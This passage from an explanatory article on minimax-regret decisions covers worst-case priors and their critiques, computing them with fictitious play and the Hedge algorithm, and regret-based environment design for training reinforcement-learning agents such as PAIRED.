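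Policy-dependent distributions give inconsistent values when updated on evidence. The mixture of two parameters puts the probability of a defective ladder at 7/27 for the plan of following the test and 9/11 for the plan of always using the ladder. Both plans involve using the ladder after a good result, but the updated probabilities of a defect are about 0.04 and 1/3, so the expected payoffs of using it are about 0.59 and −2.67. The same action after the same evidence has two values, depending on what the chooser would have done after a *bad* result. Λ therefore can't be a single person's estimate of whether the ladder is safe.

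#### Whether the updated distribution is credible

A fixed worst-case distribution avoids this problem, but it may still not be a sensible belief after updating. Lim and Park discuss an example from Stoye in which a fair coin toss assigns each patient to an old or a new treatment. By chance, 1,000 patients get the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. Minimax regret selects the old treatment.

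One worst-case distribution shows why. It gives positive probability to only two possibilities. In both, one treatment's recovery rate is as far above one half as the other's is below, and they differ only in which treatment has the higher rate. A recovery under the new treatment and a failure under the old one are then equally good evidence for the new treatment. The data contain 99 + 450 = 549 such cases and 551 that favour the old treatment. Lim and Park prove that every worst-case distribution for this problem sets the difference between the recovery rates to the same size, about 0.023. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Updating can't correct the assumed difference, because Bayes' rule never gives positive probability to a possibility that started with zero.

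Lim and Park conclude that a reasonable person would abandon the plan on seeing such data. They find milder cases in a Saudi experiment, which tested whether telling men how many other men support women working made them more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 23.3% of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up, compared with 6.2% of the 16 who did not receive it. A conventional one-sided test favours giving the information, but the minimax regret choice is to withhold it.

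Their Theorem 2 characterises a different rule that avoids such reversals. The chooser has probabilities for the possible data and, for each possible result, a set of distributions over θ that they would then take seriously. For each result, they find the largest expected regret across the distributions in its set, and they minimise the average of these values over the data. Most of what is new comes from two axioms. The first requires that options nobody picks not matter when payoffs depend only on the data. The second requires that a comparison of actions after one result not depend on the plan for other results, which is the condition that Λ broke for the ladder. The sets need not come from Bayes' rule. For example, they could contain every distribution over the values in a confidence interval, and the rule then selects whichever treatment had the higher recovery rate in the trial. Unlike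 ordinary minimax regret, this rule requires the chooser to have probabilities for the data before seeing them.

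## Finding worst-case distributions by computation

One equation gives the worst-case distribution when there are two policies and three parameters. Linear programming gives an exact answer for any finite list of policies and parameters, but a trial with a few hundred patients allows more decision rules than a computer could list. Researchers therefore often simulate repeated play of the regret game, which approaches the saddle point step by step.

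### Replying to past play

One such method is fictitious play. In each round, each side picks a best reply to the mixture of the other side's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any finite zero-sum game, the payoff that each side's average play guarantees converges to the value of the game.

Suppose the chooser starts with A. The adversary replies with θ1, where A's regret is 2. θ2 would do equally well, but the adversary always uses θ1 instead. B has no regret under θ1, so the chooser plays B next. The chooser's record is now half A and half B. Its expected regret is 1 under θ1 and 2.5 under θ3, so the adversary switches to θ3. Against a record of half θ1 and half θ3, A has an expected regret of 1 and B has 2.5, so the chooser goes back to A. When two replies are equally good, a player repeats the one it played most recently.

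| Round | Chooser plays | Share of A so far | Adversary plays | Share of θ3 so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | θ1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | θ3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | A | 0.667 | θ3 | 0.667 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 4 | A | 0.75 | θ1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | B | 0.7 | θ3 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | A | 0.73 | θ1 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | A | 0.725 | θ1 | 0.293 | 1.41 | 1.45 |

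The upper bound is the maximum regret of the chooser's average mixture. The lower bound is the smallest expected regret any policy can have against the adversary's average distribution. The minimax value, 10/7 or about 1.43, always lies between them.

The averages approach 5/7 (0.714) and 2/7 (0.286), but slowly and unevenly. The share of θ3 is further from its target after 100 rounds than after 10. The replies themselves never settle, and the runs of identical replies get longer. The chooser plays A in every round from 808 to 900, B from 901 to 937, and then A again. Stopping the program and using the chooser's latest reply would give a maximum regret of 2 or 5.

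*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) recommends keeping the best mixture found so far, because the bounds don't improve in every round. In this example, the adversary's average is exactly optimal after 7 rounds and the chooser's after 14. The best lower and upper bounds are then both 10/7, which proves that the best mixture found is optimal.

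### A method with a known number of rounds

Fictitious play can be very slow in some games, and Guggenberger and Huang give no general limit on how long it takes. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Hedge algorithm, which has such a limit. Each policy starts with a weight of 1, and the chooser mixes the policies in proportion to their weights. The adversary replies with the parameter where this mixture has the most regret. The program then reduces the weight of policies with high regret by multiplying each policy's weight by e^(−ηR), where R is that policy's regret under the adversary's parameter and η is a small step size.

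The result is the average of the mixtures from all the rounds, not the last mixture. If there are I policies and no regret exceeds M, the maximum regret of this average is within ε of the minimax value after

T = 2M² ln(I) / ε²

rounds (rounded up), with η = ε/M². For A and B, M is 5 and I is 2, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes at most 3,466 rounds. A million policies with the same M would take only about twenty times as many, because I enters through its logarithm. Accuracy is more expensive, since reducing ε to a tenth requires a hundred times as many rounds. The program can stop early if the upper and lower bounds are already close enough.

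The average of the adversary's replies is a distribution that forces an expected regret within ε of the highest possible. But Aradillas Fernández and colleagues warn that a best reply to such a distribution may be far from minimax. In the running example, p3 = 0.28 forces an expected regret of 1.4, within 0.03 of the highest possible, yet its only best reply is B, whose maximum regret is 5. At p3 = 0.29, the only best reply is A. Calculating the distribution more precisely doesn't help, because the chooser is indifferent between A and B even under the exact worst-case distribution.

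A common procedure, often called the Chamberlain algorithm, looks for an approximate worst-case distribution and then reports a best reply to it. That reply may not be approximately minimax, as Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show in an example about choosing between two treatments. It is safer to keep the best reply from every round of the algorithm and choose among them at random.

### Computed rules for choosing treatments

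Guggenberger and Huang tested fictitious play on a trial of two treatments with 300 patients each, where every patient either recovers or doesn't. There are about 10^13,636 possible rules, even counting only deterministic ones that treat the two treatments symmetrically. The exact minimax regret was already known to be 0.006940, or about 0.7 percentage points of recovery. After 2,000 rounds, which took 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the program produced a rule with a maximum regret of 0.006939. This figure can be slightly below the true minimum because the program lets the adversary choose recovery rates only from a finite grid.

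The program doesn't have to compare all those rules, because the adversary's distribution is fixed while the chooser responds. Minimising expected regret is then the same as maximising expected utility, which the program can do separately for each possible trial result. For each result, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule and picks the treatment with the higher expected recovery rate. This shortcut fails if the distribution depends on the whole policy, for the same reason as in the ladder example.

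The adversary's replies are harder to compute because the program searches the whole grid for them, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of treatments. For outcomes that can be anything between 0 and 1, Guggenberger and Huang avoid a new calculation by randomly converting each outcome to a success or failure, so that an outcome of 0.7 becomes a success with probability 0.7. They prove that applying the computed rule to the converted data preserves its minimax-regret guarantee.

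Joo searches directly for the worst-case distribution instead. In a trial with several arms, this distribution needs only as many lists of true averages as there are arms, so there are few numbers to find. But the objective has many near-optimal points, so Joo starts the search from many random places. The expected regret should be the same under every list at the solution, which provides a way to check it.

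In one example with three arms, the estimates for the first two have a variance of 1 and the estimate for the third has a variance of 5.

| Best arm | Probability | Its lead over the next-best arm | Expected regret of the computed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.249 | 0.735 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.748 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.433 | 1.965 | 0.526 |

The distribution makes the noisy third arm the most likely to be best, and by a larger margin, even though the resulting rule requires stronger evidence to select it. When all three variances are equal, each arm has about a one-third probability of being best, and picking the highest estimate is optimal. The best reply is unique here, so it is safe to report if the distribution is exact.

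Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also apply their method to deciding where to run a policy experiment whose results will guide decisions elsewhere. Choosing a site uniformly at random was usually not close to minimax. When one site was the most similar to every place where the policy might be introduced, the computed rule selected it almost every time.

### Worst-case priors for learning agents

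In 2023, Kleine Buening and colleagues reported three experiments on agents that learn as they act. In one, the agent chose between two slot machines with unknown success rates, and each reward counted 0.9 times as much as the one before. The adversary chose a beta distribution for each machine's success rate, and the agent responded optimally. The worst-case choice was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for both machines, which is close to the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), but puts slightly more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With more machines, or when later rewards counted for more, the worst-case distribution was more concentrated around one half.

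For a finite set of environments, they found the worst-case distribution by repeatedly discarding distributions that couldn't be it. In the running example, the best reply at p3 = 0.5 is A. Its expected regret falls as p3 rises, so the agent can achieve lower regret at any higher p3, and the program can discard those values. At p3 = 0.25 the best reply is B, whose expected regret rises with p3, so the program can discard all lower values. Further cuts narrow the range toward the worst case, p3 = 2/7. They also applied the method to randomly generated environments in which the agent acts for five steps. In five tests with 16 environments each, the minimax-regret policy had a clearly lower worst-case regret than the best reply to a uniform prior.

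The last experiment allowed infinitely many environments, each with five states and two actions, and gave the agent 1,000 steps. The program alternated between small changes to the policy that lowered expected regret and small changes to the prior that raised it. This method was not guaranteed to find a true minimax solution. Kleine Buening and colleagues then compared the resulting policy with the best replies to the uniform prior and to the computed worst-case prior, testing all three under six priors. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust over the six priors as a whole. The best reply to the worst-case prior did less well, which is consistent with the warning about best replies above.

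### Training against an environment generator

For agents controlled by neural networks, even one environment's best achievable payoff is usually unknown, so a program can't calculate regret directly. The 2020 training method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. In each round:

1. a generator builds an environment, for example by placing the walls and goal of a maze;
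2. the agent being trained (the protagonist) and a second agent (the antagonist) both attempt it several times;
3. the program takes the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score as the estimated regret;
4. it updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this gap, and the protagonist to reduce it.

If the antagonist plays optimally, the gap in expected payoffs is the protagonist's true regret. Otherwise the gap can be smaller than the regret. For example, a solvable maze that neither agent can solve gives a gap of zero, although the protagonist's regret there is large. When the agents also earn more for finishing quickly, the largest gap tends to come from the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

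PAIRED never computes the explicit Λ(π), because it only needs to improve the current protagonist in the current environments. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and antagonist are jointly a best reply to it. At such an equilibrium, the protagonist's policy is also a best reply to the generator's distribution, so the two form a saddle point and the distribution is a fixed worst case. It depends on the policy only during training. If the generator and antagonist don't coordinate, the proof guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment.

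Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that a person had designed and that the agents had never seen.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary that minimises the agent's score | 10% | 0% |
| Random environments | 0% | 0% |

They also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary pushed on its joints. When they removed the limits on the adversary's strength, an adversary trained to minimise the robot's score made the task impossible and drove the score to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with changes in mass and friction.

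These results show that regret is a useful training signal, but they don't show that the agents reached minimax regret. Unlike fictitious play, the method provides no lower bound to compare with. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that training can fail badly. The generator may have to set more than 169 features of a maze before it gets any feedback, and it often settles on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never recovered. After five million training steps, it still couldn't drive round simple tracks that the antagonist handled easily, so the generator kept producing simple tracks. Mediratta and colleagues got better results by rewarding variety, by having the protagonist imitate the antagonist, or by replacing the trained generator with random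 edits to existing environments.

### When learning stalls

Maximising regret can misdirect training even when regret is measured exactly. In 2024, Beukman and colleagues gave a regret-maximising adversary the exact regrets for a set of mazes. It soon sampled almost nothing but T-shaped mazes, because the agent can't get its regret below 1 in them. The agent did poorly on ordinary mazes, although it could still have improved there.

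Another of their tests has 64 levers, one of which is correct. The correct lever earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, but when the agent isn't told which lever is correct, the program multiplies these payoffs by 10. Guessing then has an expected regret of about 19.7, while an agent told the answer has a regret of at most 2. The adversary therefore almost always hides the answer, and the agent never learns to pull the correct lever when told which it is.

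To fix this, they solve a series of regret games. The program first finds a minimax-regret policy and the environments its adversary uses. It then fixes the agent's behaviour after every observation sequence that could occur in those environments, and minimises maximum regret over the remaining environments by changing only what the agent does after other sequences. Repeating this never raises the overall maximum regret. With this refinement, the agent always pulled the correct lever when told which one it was, and did no worse when it had to guess. The refined method also did much better in a simulated walking task where the adversary could instead set an unanswerable guessing game.

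| Simulated robot | Score with ordinary regret training | Score with the refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

A probabilistic representation of the refined method also has to include a sequence of distributions, rather than a single worst-case distribution that can ignore the ordinary mazes. Each later distribution covers environments that the earlier ones left out. Beukman and colleagues prove that the resulting agent acts as if it had a belief about its environment after every sequence of observations it could encounter, including those the first distribution rules out.

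The proofs again assume that training reaches equilibrium at each stage, which the program doesn't guarantee. Beukman and colleagues also designed their tests to include regret that no agent could avoid. They note that stalling was seldom a major problem in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. Researchers were still pursuing better estimates in 2026, and these could make stalling more common.
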